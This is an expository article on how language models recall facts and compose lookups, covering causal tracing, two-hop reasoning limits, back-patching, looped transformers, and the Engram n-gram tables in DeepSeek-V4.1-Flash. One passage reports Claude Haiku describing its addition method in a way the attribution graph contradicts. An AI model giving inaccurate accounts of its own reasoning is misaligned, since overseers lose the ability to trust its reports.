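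Interventions show that the two paths are largely separate. When Anthropic's researchers inhibited the features for the 6 in 36, the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact, but the model answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9+9. But inhibiting the features for the 9 in 59 gave 91, while the same logic predicts 92 (from 6+6), so the account is incomplete.

Haiku also uses these lookup features outside arithmetic prompts. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so its volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 helps Haiku predict the year in a citation of that volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

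A lookup can also supply an intermediate result. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4+5 push the model towards writing "9". Other features, which detect that a multiplication follows, help later layers use the 9 to reach 27.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method schools teach, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The attribution graph shows a quite different method.

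### How a name gathers facts

Research on stored facts began earlier than research on these sums. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that locates where a model processes a fact. They ran a GPT model on a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in", then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Colosseum", so that "Rome" became unlikely. In a third run they kept the noise but restored the original vector at one token and one layer. The indirect effect of that position is

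$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Rome}) - P_{\text{noised}}(\text{Rome})$$

Averaging this over many facts shows which token positions and layers matter. In GPT models, the results pointed to the MLPs in early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject ("um" in this example). Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers together, which makes the exact depth uncertain.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) found that once attention has combined the tokens of a name, early MLPs add many attributes to the vector at its last token, a process called enrichment. For "Colosseum", these might include being an amphitheatre, being ancient and being in Rome. Attention heads at the end of the prompt then extract the attribute needed to complete the prompt.

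To test whether extraction depends on enrichment, Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's vectors with versions from earlier layers, before enrichment was complete. This reduced the rate of successful extraction by up to 50%. In successful extractions, the correct attribute ranked first among all vocabulary tokens in the attention output, but only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention had to select it from the many things in that vector.

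Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied a narrower task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. They proposed that the model builds something like an embedding for the whole name at its last token, with the person's attributes along separate directions, and called this the multi-token embedding hypothesis. Adding "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" hardly changed the last token's vector, as you'd expect if early layers were mainly processing the name.

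The team also extracted five MLP layers that could recall an athlete's sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of names. They then tried to find out how the neurons store the facts, and by their own account mostly failed. So researchers can trace a lookup to a group of layers without being able to read the individual facts stored there.

The answer depends on other words in the prompt as well as on attributes of the name. In an 18-layer research model, Anthropic's researchers traced the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". A feature in layer 1 (6% or 11% of the way through, depending on how the layers are counted) already detected the two-token name and led to features for basketball. Separately, "plays" and "sport" raised the scores of sports in general. Inhibiting the features on either path strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other path.

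### Newer tests of the same account

By 2023, the usual account of factual recall had three stages: early attention combines the tokens of a name, early MLPs look up the attributes of the person or thing named, and later attention extracts the right one. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) tested the lookup stage in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, it used 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

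To find the point where the model could stop processing the name, they first froze the vectors at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer by copying them into all later layers. The earliest layer at which they could freeze the vectors and the model still answered "German" is where the necessary processing of the name ends.

They then searched for layers that could be skipped. To test a set of layers, they replaced the vectors at the name for those layers with ones from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary. Finally, they repeated the search without the limit on depth, to see whether later layers could serve the same function. Layer numbers in the table count from zero.

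| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in total | 32 | 36 |
| Last layer needed at the name (average) | 4.6 (18%) | 8.0 (25%) |
| Number of layers needed (average) | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Prompts with an alternative set of layers | 80% | 83% |
| Last layer of the alternative set (average) | 13.9 (47%) | 18.1 (53%) |

These results support the early timing on average, although for some facts the model had to keep processing the name until layer 15 or even 20. But the results count against the idea that each fact sits in one particular MLP. Nearly every fact needed several layers, and these were often not consecutive. In Llama, 33% of the sets of necessary layers skipped at least one layer, and in Qwen, 79% did.

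Freezing the vector shows that the model needs no further work at the name, but the vector may not yet contain "German" in a usable form, because later layers can still do some of the retrieval at the end of the prompt. Hochman and colleagues also supplied the finished vector to later layers while replacing what earlier layers had produced at the name. This restored the answer for only 56% of the facts in Llama and 44% in Qwen. In the other cases, later tokens must also have needed information from the name's earlier layers.

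The alternative sets of layers are harder to interpret because Hochman and colleagues found them by intervening, and they acknowledge that the model may not use them in a normal run. The depth where the sets ended also varied with the method. It was 59% and 61% when the skipped layers received the current vector for Merkel, and 47% and 53% when those layers received one for Gates. Still, if deeper layers can often do the same lookup, ablating one early layer is a poor test of whether that layer stores a fact.

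Causal tracing has held up fairly well on diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied it to four models, including diffusion models. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. The early peak was weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts they recalled with similar confidence, so recall seems to be more spread out in those models.

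Many facts depend on more than a name and a relation; who a country's president is, for example, also depends on the year. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied such facts in four open models and found two routes by which the year affects the answer. In one, the year changes the vector at the subject's last token, and attention then reads the right answer from there. In the other, attention carries the year directly to the end of the prompt, where MLPs turn it into a preference for the right answer. The models used both routes for most questions, and the two contributions added together. Enriching the name is therefore an important part of recall, but later MLPs can also contribute.

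### Two lookups in a row

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, before it can retrieve his spouse, Yoko Ono. Lennon is the middle entity, whom the prompt never names and the model doesn't have to name in its output. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied where in a model these two steps happen.

They built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata and tested six models from the Llama and Pythia families. A model might get the answer by a shortcut, so for each model they removed questions that it could answer without the song's title or without the word "performer". For instance, if a model completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", its correct answer to the full question is weak evidence that it first identified the performer.

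This filter can't remove every shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) use a stricter filter that excludes questions whose starting entity and answer may have appeared together in the training data.

From the remaining questions, Biran and colleagues took two samples for each model. One contained questions that the model answered correctly. The other contained questions that it got wrong despite answering both halves correctly when asked separately. For example, a model could name Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Ono as his spouse, but couldn't name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine".

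To find out which entity a vector represented, they copied the vector into another prompt that led the model to name and describe the entity, much as Kaplan and colleagues did with split words. They did this for the last token of "Imagine" and the last token of the whole prompt. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first appeared in correctly answered questions, as a fraction of the total number of layers.

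| Model | Layers in total | Middle entity, at "Imagine" | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 (14%) | 13.5 (38%) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 (17%) | 14.1 (44%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (19%) | 16.9 (42%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (28%) | 16.2 (51%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (28%) | 13.5 (42%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (34%) | 30.7 (38%) |

On average, the middle entity appears before the answer in all six models, but within the first fifth of the layers in only three. The method found the middle entity at "Imagine" in only 46% to 75% of correctly answered questions. In the rest, the model may have represented Lennon in a form that the test didn't detect, or found the answer in another way.

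Between the two steps, information about Lennon has to reach the last token. Biran and colleagues looked for this transfer by blocking attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and by checking whether Lennon appeared at the last token. They detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of correct cases, on average 31% to 40% of the way through the model's layers.

### Running out of layers

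Enrichment explains how a model can store both facts and still fail. When a prompt contains the name "John Lennon", the early layers add facts about him to the name's last token. In the "Imagine" question, the model identifies Lennon only after several layers have run. If those layers store the fact about his spouse, the model can't go back to them. It has to retrieve the fact from the remaining layers, and there are fewer of these the later it identifies Lennon.

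Biran and colleagues report that models generally identified the middle entity at a later layer when they failed, but the difference is clear in only some models. In Llama 3 8B, the average layer was 8.9 when the model succeeded and 11.9 when it failed. In Llama 3 70B, it rose from 27.1 to 29.2. In Llama 2 7B it rose by 0.2, and in two other models it fell slightly.

The order of events in Llama 3 8B is more suggestive. When the model succeeded, it identified the middle entity at layer 8.9 on average, and the first transfer to the last token came at layer 10.2. When it failed, the transfer came at layer 7.5, well before it identified the middle entity at layer 11.9. The last token may therefore have received information about the song before the model had identified Lennon. However, the test for a transfer was looser in failed cases, where blocking attention only had to change the output.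 In successful cases, it had to make a correct answer wrong.

If useful facts lie in layers the model has already passed, returning a later state to those layers should help. Biran and colleagues call this back-patching. They saved the vector at one position after a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. The remaining layers then ran as usual. This gives the model another pass through some of its layers without training or new information.

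Back-patching at the end of "Imagine" produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model, and back-patching at the last token of the prompt did so for 36% to 62%. In Llama 2 13B, patches at the last token worked best when they moved a vector from the upper layers to the lower ones. This fits the idea that lower layers hold facts that the model couldn't access on its first pass.

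These percentages are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and some may succeed by luck. Biran and colleagues say back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows in advance which pair to use. But their results show that the model often had the information it needed, and that running the same layers in a different order could produce the answer.

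### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Back-patching repairs failures, but it doesn't show that a model relies on the middle entity when it succeeds. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Haiku does, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

As expected, the attribution graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

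The researchers then changed the middle step by suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals.

This is stronger evidence than decoding a middle entity from a vector, because the answer changed to match the new state. It covers only a few prompts in one model, though Anthropic has since used the method to trace multi-step reasoning in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Such graphs gave Anthropic's team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also depend on a feature dictionary that reproduces the model imperfectly. *Language Model Circuits Are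 Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by tracing circuits through the model's own MLP neurons.

### Writing the middle step down

The limit on layers applies to what a model can compute before it writes the next token. If the model first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", those tokens become input and pass through every layer, including the early ones that add facts to names. The model then needs only one lookup to find Lennon's spouse.

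A model can also combine written and hidden reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model able to take two reasoning steps for each one it writes could reason twice as far in a text of the same length. Better hidden reasoning therefore still matters for models that write out their work, and it lets a reader see less of the reasoning.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) compared written and silent reasoning using made-up facts, which rule out shortcuts from earlier training. After fine-tuning on such facts, models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could combine two of them in writing but not silently. They could sometimes answer silently when one fact was made up and the other was real. One possible explanation, which the study didn't test, is that fine-tuning stores a new fact in too few layers, while a model has learned real facts in many contexts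 and can retrieve them at several depths.

### Do current models still have this limit?

Newer models do much better. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required models to answer immediately. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-step questions, their scores were 3.9%, 7% and 34%. No model scored clearly above chance on four steps. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning directly, so he counted any response that returned reasoning text as wrong. There is still a small chance that Gemini sometimes reasoned without returning the text, which would have inflated its scores.

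Models were much less accurate when one lookup depended on the result of earlier ones. When they had to add two facts, such as an element's atomic number and a person's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro got 89% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 86%. A model can look up both of these facts at the same time. When the models also had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, Gemini's accuracy fell to 36% and Claude's to 7%. The extra lookup can't start until the sum is ready, so it has to happen in later layers.

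Models do better when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables listing the possible answers for each step and repeated the problem several times. The model then answered all the two- and three-step questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step ones. The comparison is imperfect because finding a match in a table is easier than recalling a fact, but the result suggests that a model can take several steps in one forward pass, and that retrieving stored facts in later layers is a large part of the difficulty.

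The number of layers can't be the whole explanation either. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as meaningless filler raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. Filler gives the model more positions to compute at, but a computation still can't pass through more layers, because each position can read only what earlier layers wrote at the others. The extra positions may allow several attempts at the same lookup, or give information more chances to arrive in time for later layers to use it.

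Training larger models on ordinary text only slowly improves their ability to answer questions that take more than one step. *Physics of Language Models* tested models from a suite of 64 training runs on a simple question about birth years. Without background text, every model scored at least 99% when one step was enough, but most scored close to chance when the answer required going through another person. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

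GPT-6 Astra seems to have moved the limit further. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (September 2026), Rohan Subramani compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. One group of prompts described a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The descriptions of the city became more and more indirect from prompt to prompt.

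| How the prompt identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani ran each prompt 20 or 50 times per model and describes the comparison as unsystematic. Even so, the differences are large, and Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer. Astra still reaches the limit, but several steps later than the models Biran and colleagues studied.

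The architecture may be part of the reason. Astra reportedly passes its internal state through some of the same layers more than once, a design called a looped transformer (Fortune, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). OpenAI said it had limited how much the model does this. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that Astra's depth of computation isn't much greater than GPT-4's. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, notes that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, just as adding ordinary layers does.

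Subramani suggests that looping helps even at a similar total depth because it gives the model another chance to retrieve facts from early layers. This would be much like back-patching, except that the model does it on every pass and has learned to use it. A looped model can also return a whole vector to the early layers, whereas a model that writes out a step returns only a token. The explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can easily separate the effect of looping from that of Astra's size or training.

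Experiments on small models suggest that looping alone isn't enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained several designs on synthetic facts and tested them on two-step questions whose middle entity had never appeared in a two-step training example. A standard transformer and an ordinary looped one both answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then built three looped models that return the middle entity to the start as a token embedding, the form in which early layers normally receive a name. Two of the three answered almost every question.

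That success came when Zhang and Chen trained the models only on the answers. When they trained the models to predict every token, as is normal for language models, accuracy on these questions rose and then declined. The models could still recall both facts, but the second lookup caused the decline.

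## Moving lookup into a separate table: Engram and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

A model has to combine the same tokens to recognise "Princess of Wales" every time the phrase appears, although the result hardly changes from one text to the next. In an earlier experiment, this recognition developed gradually over several layers. Researchers took the vector at "Wales" in "Diana, Princess of Wales" from different layers and had a model describe what it represented. The model described a country in the United Kingdom for layers 1 and 2, a title held by queens for layer 4, and the title of the Prince of Wales's wife for layer 5. The descriptions first mentioned Diana at layer 6.

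*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, January 2026) uses this example to argue that models waste early layers rebuilding information they could look up. The paper, from Peking University and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, proposes Engram, a module that stores vectors for short sequences of tokens in a large table. If early layers use much of their computation on fixed phrases, a model with such a table should have more capacity for other work. Engram tests this more cleanly than deleting layers would, because the model has the table throughout training and can adapt to it.

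### How the table works

At each position, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three. It first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. That still leaves almost 10 billion possible pairs and nearly a quadrillion triples, far too many to have a row each. Engram therefore uses a hash function, a fixed piece of arithmetic that converts any pattern into a row number:

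$$e_{t,n,k} = E_{n,k}\big[\varphi_{n,k}(g_{t,n})\big]$$

Here $g_{t,n}$ is the pattern of $n$ tokens ending at position $t$, $\varphi_{n,k}$ is the hash function, and $E_{n,k}$ is the table. Unrelated patterns sometimes hash to the same row. To reduce the effect of these collisions, Engram keeps eight tables for each pattern length, each with its own hash function, so two patterns that collide in one table are unlikely to collide in the others.

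Suppose "Princess of Wales" is three tokens long. At "Wales", the model retrieves eight vectors for "of Wales" and eight for "Princess of Wales", and joins them into one long vector $e_t$. The lookup uses no attention or MLP, because the row numbers depend only on the tokens.

The retrieved vectors are the same in every context, so Engram needs a way to ignore them when they don't fit. One learned matrix turns $e_t$ into a key $k_t$ and another turns it into a value $v_t$. A gate then compares the key with $h_t$, the residual stream at that position:

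$$\alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h_t)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(k_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the score to a number between 0 and 1, "norm" rescales each vector to a standard size, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Engram multiplies $v_t$ by $\alpha_t$, mixes in a little from neighbouring positions, and adds the result to the stream just before the layer's attention. If the stream at "Wales" matches the key for the royal title, $\alpha_t$ is high and the layer starts with information about the title already in the stream.

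In the examples that Cheng and colleagues show, which they chose as the clearest cases, the gate opens at the end of "Princess of Wales", "Alexander the Great" and "By the way". Their model has two Engram modules and, like DeepSeek-V4, four parallel residual streams, so each token has eight gates. They could not find an interpretable pattern in some of these gates.

The table also can't identify the princess in the Diana example by itself. "Diana" lies more than three tokens back, so the lookup at "Wales" retrieves the same vectors for every Princess of Wales, and attention still has to determine which one the text means. *FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out a related weakness. "The bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and a single gate can only strengthen or weaken both meanings together. *FactorEngram* instead builds each stored vector from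 shared components, each with its own gate.

### A comparison at equal size

Cheng and colleagues tested Engram in mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The baseline had 30 layers, 72 experts per layer and 26.7 billion parameters. For the Engram version, they cut the number of experts per layer to 55 and used the 5.7 billion parameters this freed for tables at layers 2 and 15 (7% and 50% of the way through the stack). Both models used 3.8 billion parameters per token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

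| Benchmark | Mainly tests | Baseline | With Engram | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | varied reasoning | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| MMLU-Redux | general knowledge | 60.6 | 64.0 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | general knowledge | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
| HumanEval | programming | 37.8 | 40.8 | 3.0 |
| MATH | competition maths | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| TriviaQA | recall of facts | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
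| PopQA | recall of facts, many of them obscure | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

The paper's abstract reports an MMLU gain of 3.4 points, but its results show 3.0. The 3.4 figure matches the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU.

Scores on the two tests of plain factual recall rose least. They should have risen most if the table's main benefit were extra room for facts. The pattern fits better with the idea that the table does some work that the rest of the model would otherwise have to do. It doesn't prove this, because Cheng and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this size, and a table may be a better use of 5.7 billion parameters than experts that the model seldom uses. Enlarging the table to 18.5 billion parameters did help with facts, raising the PopQA score by another 1.8 points.

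The model with Engram also did better on long texts. Cheng and colleagues took the finished baseline and an earlier checkpoint of the Engram model with the same training loss, then trained both further on long documents. On a test of finding several items hidden in a long text, the Engram model scored 97.0% and the baseline 84.2%. They attribute the difference to attention heads no longer having to use their capacity on neighbouring tokens.

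To find how large the table should be, Cheng and colleagues trained a separate set of smaller models, keeping the total size fixed and varying the share of idle parameters that went to the table. Loss was lowest when that share was 20–25% and rose on either side. In the larger of two training budgets, it fell from 1.7248 with no table to 1.7109 at the best split. Moving about 60% into the table cancelled the benefit, presumably because too few experts remained for work that depends on context. Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Lngram*, tried three splits with a related design and also got the best average at 25%.

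### Where the table helps most

If the table replaces work that early layers do, it should help most when the model can use it before doing that work. Cheng and colleagues tested this in a 12-layer model by placing a single table at different layers, from 1 to 12. The loss was 1.808 without a table and 1.770 with the table at layer 2 (17% of the way through), the best single position. The result was slightly worse with the table at layer 1, and the benefit shrank as the table moved deeper than layer 2.

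The Engram paper explains this as a trade-off. An earlier lookup saves more work, but the gate needs context to judge whether the retrieved vectors fit. Layer 1 has no context yet, but one round of attention seems to be enough to make the gate useful. Splitting the same table between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly further, to 1.768.

The result agrees well with Busigin and Pinter's finding that, in Llama 2, most of the joining of words split into two tokens happens in the second layer. A table at layer 2 is early enough to take over this step.

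Yang and colleagues got a different result with FactorEngram. In a 24-layer model, they judged layer 12 to be the best single position, and they used layers 10 and 12 in their main experiments. FactorEngram's gates select individual components according to context, so they may benefit more from the extra context available in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues also chose positions partly by how well the model found items hidden in long texts, while Cheng and colleagues used only loss. The best layer for a lookup therefore seems to depend on how the model filters what it retrieves and on what the designers want to improve.

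### What a model loses without its table

Cheng and colleagues also switched off the tables in the finished 27B model. On tests of factual knowledge, it kept 29% to 44% of its normal performance, and TriviaQA dropped the most. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text, it kept 81% to 93%.

In the training comparison, however, adding the tables hardly improved factual recall. Both results make sense if the tables hold facts that the baseline stores in its experts, so that the total number of stored facts is about the same. Cheng and colleagues warn that the model never trained with its tables off, so some of the damage may come from putting it in an unfamiliar state. They report only the two kinds of task where they consider the signal clearest.

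There is also evidence from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released in September 2026. It has 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the language model. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the tables cover patterns of two to four tokens and sit at layers 1 and 14 of 40, counting from zero, or 5% and 38% of the way through. DeepSeek chose these positions to balance memory use during training, so they aren't evidence about where lookup works best.

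Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar memory, which covers patterns of two and three tokens and feeds into the second layer. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every entry in both models' lookup tables to zero. The table below gives accuracy in percent. NQ-open consists of questions that people typed into a search engine, and CMMLU is a multiple-choice exam in Chinese.

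| Benchmark | DeepSeek, intact | DeepSeek, no tables | Share kept | Qwen, intact | Qwen, no tables | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 52.4 | 15.6 | 30% | 39.6 | 26.7 | 67% |
| NQ-open | 32.7 | 23.4 | 71% | 32.9 | 27.8 | 84% |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 83% | 75.4 | 65.7 | 87% |
| CMMLU | 89.5 | 81.4 | 91% | 88.8 | 84.3 | 95% |

DeepSeek's model lost 36.8 points on PopQA, more than two thirds of its score. Its answers were still well formed but contained the wrong facts. A general breakdown would probably have garbled the answers as well, so this loss looks much more like missing knowledge.

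The 27B model kept 29% of its performance on TriviaQA, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash kept 83%, so the role of a table can vary widely between models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is bigger and probably also stores the better-known facts in its other parameters, relying on the tables mainly for obscure ones.

The gates support this. For the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", Chen and colleagues found a gate of only 0.035 at "The", but between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens that make up "Pianoplayers". They also counted how often each table row came up in a sample of 115 million tokens. Rows that came up more than 1,000 times accounted for 32% of the lookups for two-token patterns in PopQA prompts, but under 4% of what the tables contributed, by a measure that combines the gate with the size of the stored vector. Rows that never came up accounted for 14% of the lookups and 23% of the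 contribution.

So the deployed tables are used less for common phrases than the original argument suggests. Rare names get large gates, while common phrases get small ones, presumably because the other layers handle them well enough. Chen and colleagues mention a small Engram model whose gates favoured frequent patterns, but less and less as training went on, so the preference for rare names may develop only with a lot of training.

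A row's effect also depends on context. In one of DeepSeek's layers, the row for "a good" has a strong effect in "The key to a good holiday" and almost none in "there is a good and clear reason", so a fixed rule about which rows matter would miss this difference.

Chen and colleagues mainly aimed to compress the tables, but their experiments also provide a gentler test than zeroing. Rounding the entries to about one bit each lowered the PopQA score of DeepSeek's model by 3.9 points overall, with a drop of 6.2 points on the quarter of questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 1.5 points on the most-viewed quarter. In one case, the model with rounded tables named Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess as the author of *The Pianoplayers*. Because rounding leaves the model close to its normal state, these results are better evidence than complete removal that the tables hold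 obscure facts. In Qwen's model, the score also fell least on the most-viewed quarter, but the losses didn't rise steadily with obscurity.

### Other models with lookup memories

Engram is one of several designs that add a table of learned vectors to a transformer. Yang and colleagues compare some of these designs, which differ mainly in what they look up and where the result enters the model.

| Design | What it looks up | Where the result enters | How context affects it |
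|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n | single tokens | several layers | a gate for each dimension |
| STEM | single tokens | inside the MLP | the MLP's own gate |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | short token patterns | before the first layer | no gate |
| Engram | patterns of two or three tokens | chosen layers, before attention | one gate for the whole vector |
| FactorEngram | one to three tokens | middle layers, before attention | a gate for each component |

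A table of single tokens can't join tokens together, because it returns the same vector for "Wales" whatever comes before it. It works like a second embedding that the model can use later in the network. Only designs that look up longer patterns could take over detokenization.

Lngram converts the stream into short binary codes and looks up sequences of those codes instead of tokens. This lets it work with images, which have no words to look up, but the model has to run its layers up to the lookup before it can determine which rows to fetch.

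Engram's row numbers depend only on the text, so a system can fetch the rows while the first layer is still running. This lets it keep the tables in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than memory on the AI chip. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, keeping a table with 100 billion parameters in ordinary memory slowed generation by less than 3%.

### Prompt tokens that stop halfway

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also changes how many layers most prompt tokens pass through. In an ordinary transformer, each layer computes keys and values from the residual stream at its own depth, so every prompt token must pass through nearly all the layers, even if the model needs a prediction only at the last token.

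DeepSeek divides the 40 layers into a 20-layer encoder and a 20-layer decoder. For attention over the whole text, decoder layers take their keys and values from the encoder's final output:

$$C_l = H_{20}\, W_l, \qquad l > 20$$

Here $H_{20}$ contains the vectors of all tokens after layer 20 (counting from one), $W_l$ is a learned matrix, and $C_l$ contains the entries that layer $l$ uses as keys and values. In practice, the first decoder layer computes these entries and the other 19 reuse them. Once a prompt token has passed through the encoder, the decoder can attend to it, so the token does not have to go through the decoder layers.

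The exception is that every layer also has local attention over the most recent 128 tokens, whose keys and values come from that layer's own stream. The model therefore also runs the last 128 prompt tokens through the decoder. An exact calculation would need 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens, because each layer's window reaches another 128 tokens back, but DeepSeek reports that using only 128 hardly affects the answers.

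In a 100,000-token prompt, 99,872 tokens skip the upper half of the stack, which nearly halves the computation needed to process the prompt. The model uses about 8 billion parameters for each prompt token and 16 billion for each token it generates. Both Engram modules are in the encoder, so the model still performs lookups for every prompt token.

This design assumes that everything later tokens need from an earlier token is available by the halfway point. Csordás and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since skipping layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B hardly affected later tokens. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested a setup closer to DeepSeek's design in four ordinary models with 32 layers each. They froze the vectors of all earlier tokens at a chosen layer, so every layer above it read those same vectors, while the current token continued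 through the layers as usual.

When the models had to name a country's capital, freezing at about layer 16 (50%) made almost no difference. The same was true of simple sums in Llemma 7B, a model trained for maths. On SQuAD, in which the model must find an answer in a paragraph, freezing had to start later. Llama 2 7B reached its normal score when freezing started at layer 20 (63%), Yi 6B at layer 25 (78%), and Mistral 7B at layer 30 of 32 (94%).

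An ordinary model therefore can't always stop processing prompt tokens halfway through its layers without losing accuracy. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash can because it was trained this way from the start. The local attention may also help by giving the decoder fully processed versions of the most recent tokens. DeepSeek says performance stayed comparable to that of a model without the split.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also tested preventing the upper layers from attending to earlier tokens at all. Llemma's accuracy on the sums fell to chance, no matter which layer the blocking started at. Upper layers may therefore still need to read earlier tokens, as they can in DeepSeek's decoder, even when those tokens need no further processing.

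In another experiment, replacing the vector for "Italy" with the one for "France" in a question about Italy's capital changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" when done in the lower layers. The same replacement in the top third of the layers had no effect, because the current token's vector already contained the information needed for the answer.

### Does the table make a model deeper?

Cheng and colleagues make a stronger claim than that Engram improves scores. They argue that it increases a model's effective depth, because layers that no longer have to rebuild phrases can do more advanced work. Their main evidence is a comparison of the 27B model with its baseline, using a measure called CKA. CKA is high when two layers agree about which inputs resemble one another. For each Engram layer $j$, they took the five most similar baseline layers and averaged their numbers, weighted by the similarity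 $S_{ij}$:

$$a_j = \frac{\sum_i S_{ij}\, i}{\sum_i S_{ij}}$$

For layer 5 of the Engram model (17% of the way through), the result was about layer 12 (40%). The logit lens also showed that early layers were closer to the model's final prediction in the Engram model than in the baseline.

This shows that some information arrives earlier, but not that the model makes good use of the layers this frees up. Cheng and colleagues measured CKA at the last tokens of names, where the tables can help most. If a table supplies at layer 2 what the baseline takes several more layers to assemble, the two models will have similar representations at different depths, whether or not the later layers do anything useful. The logit-lens result is ambiguous for the same reason. A model that gets close to its answer sooner may use the remaining layers for harder work, or it may have less left to do.

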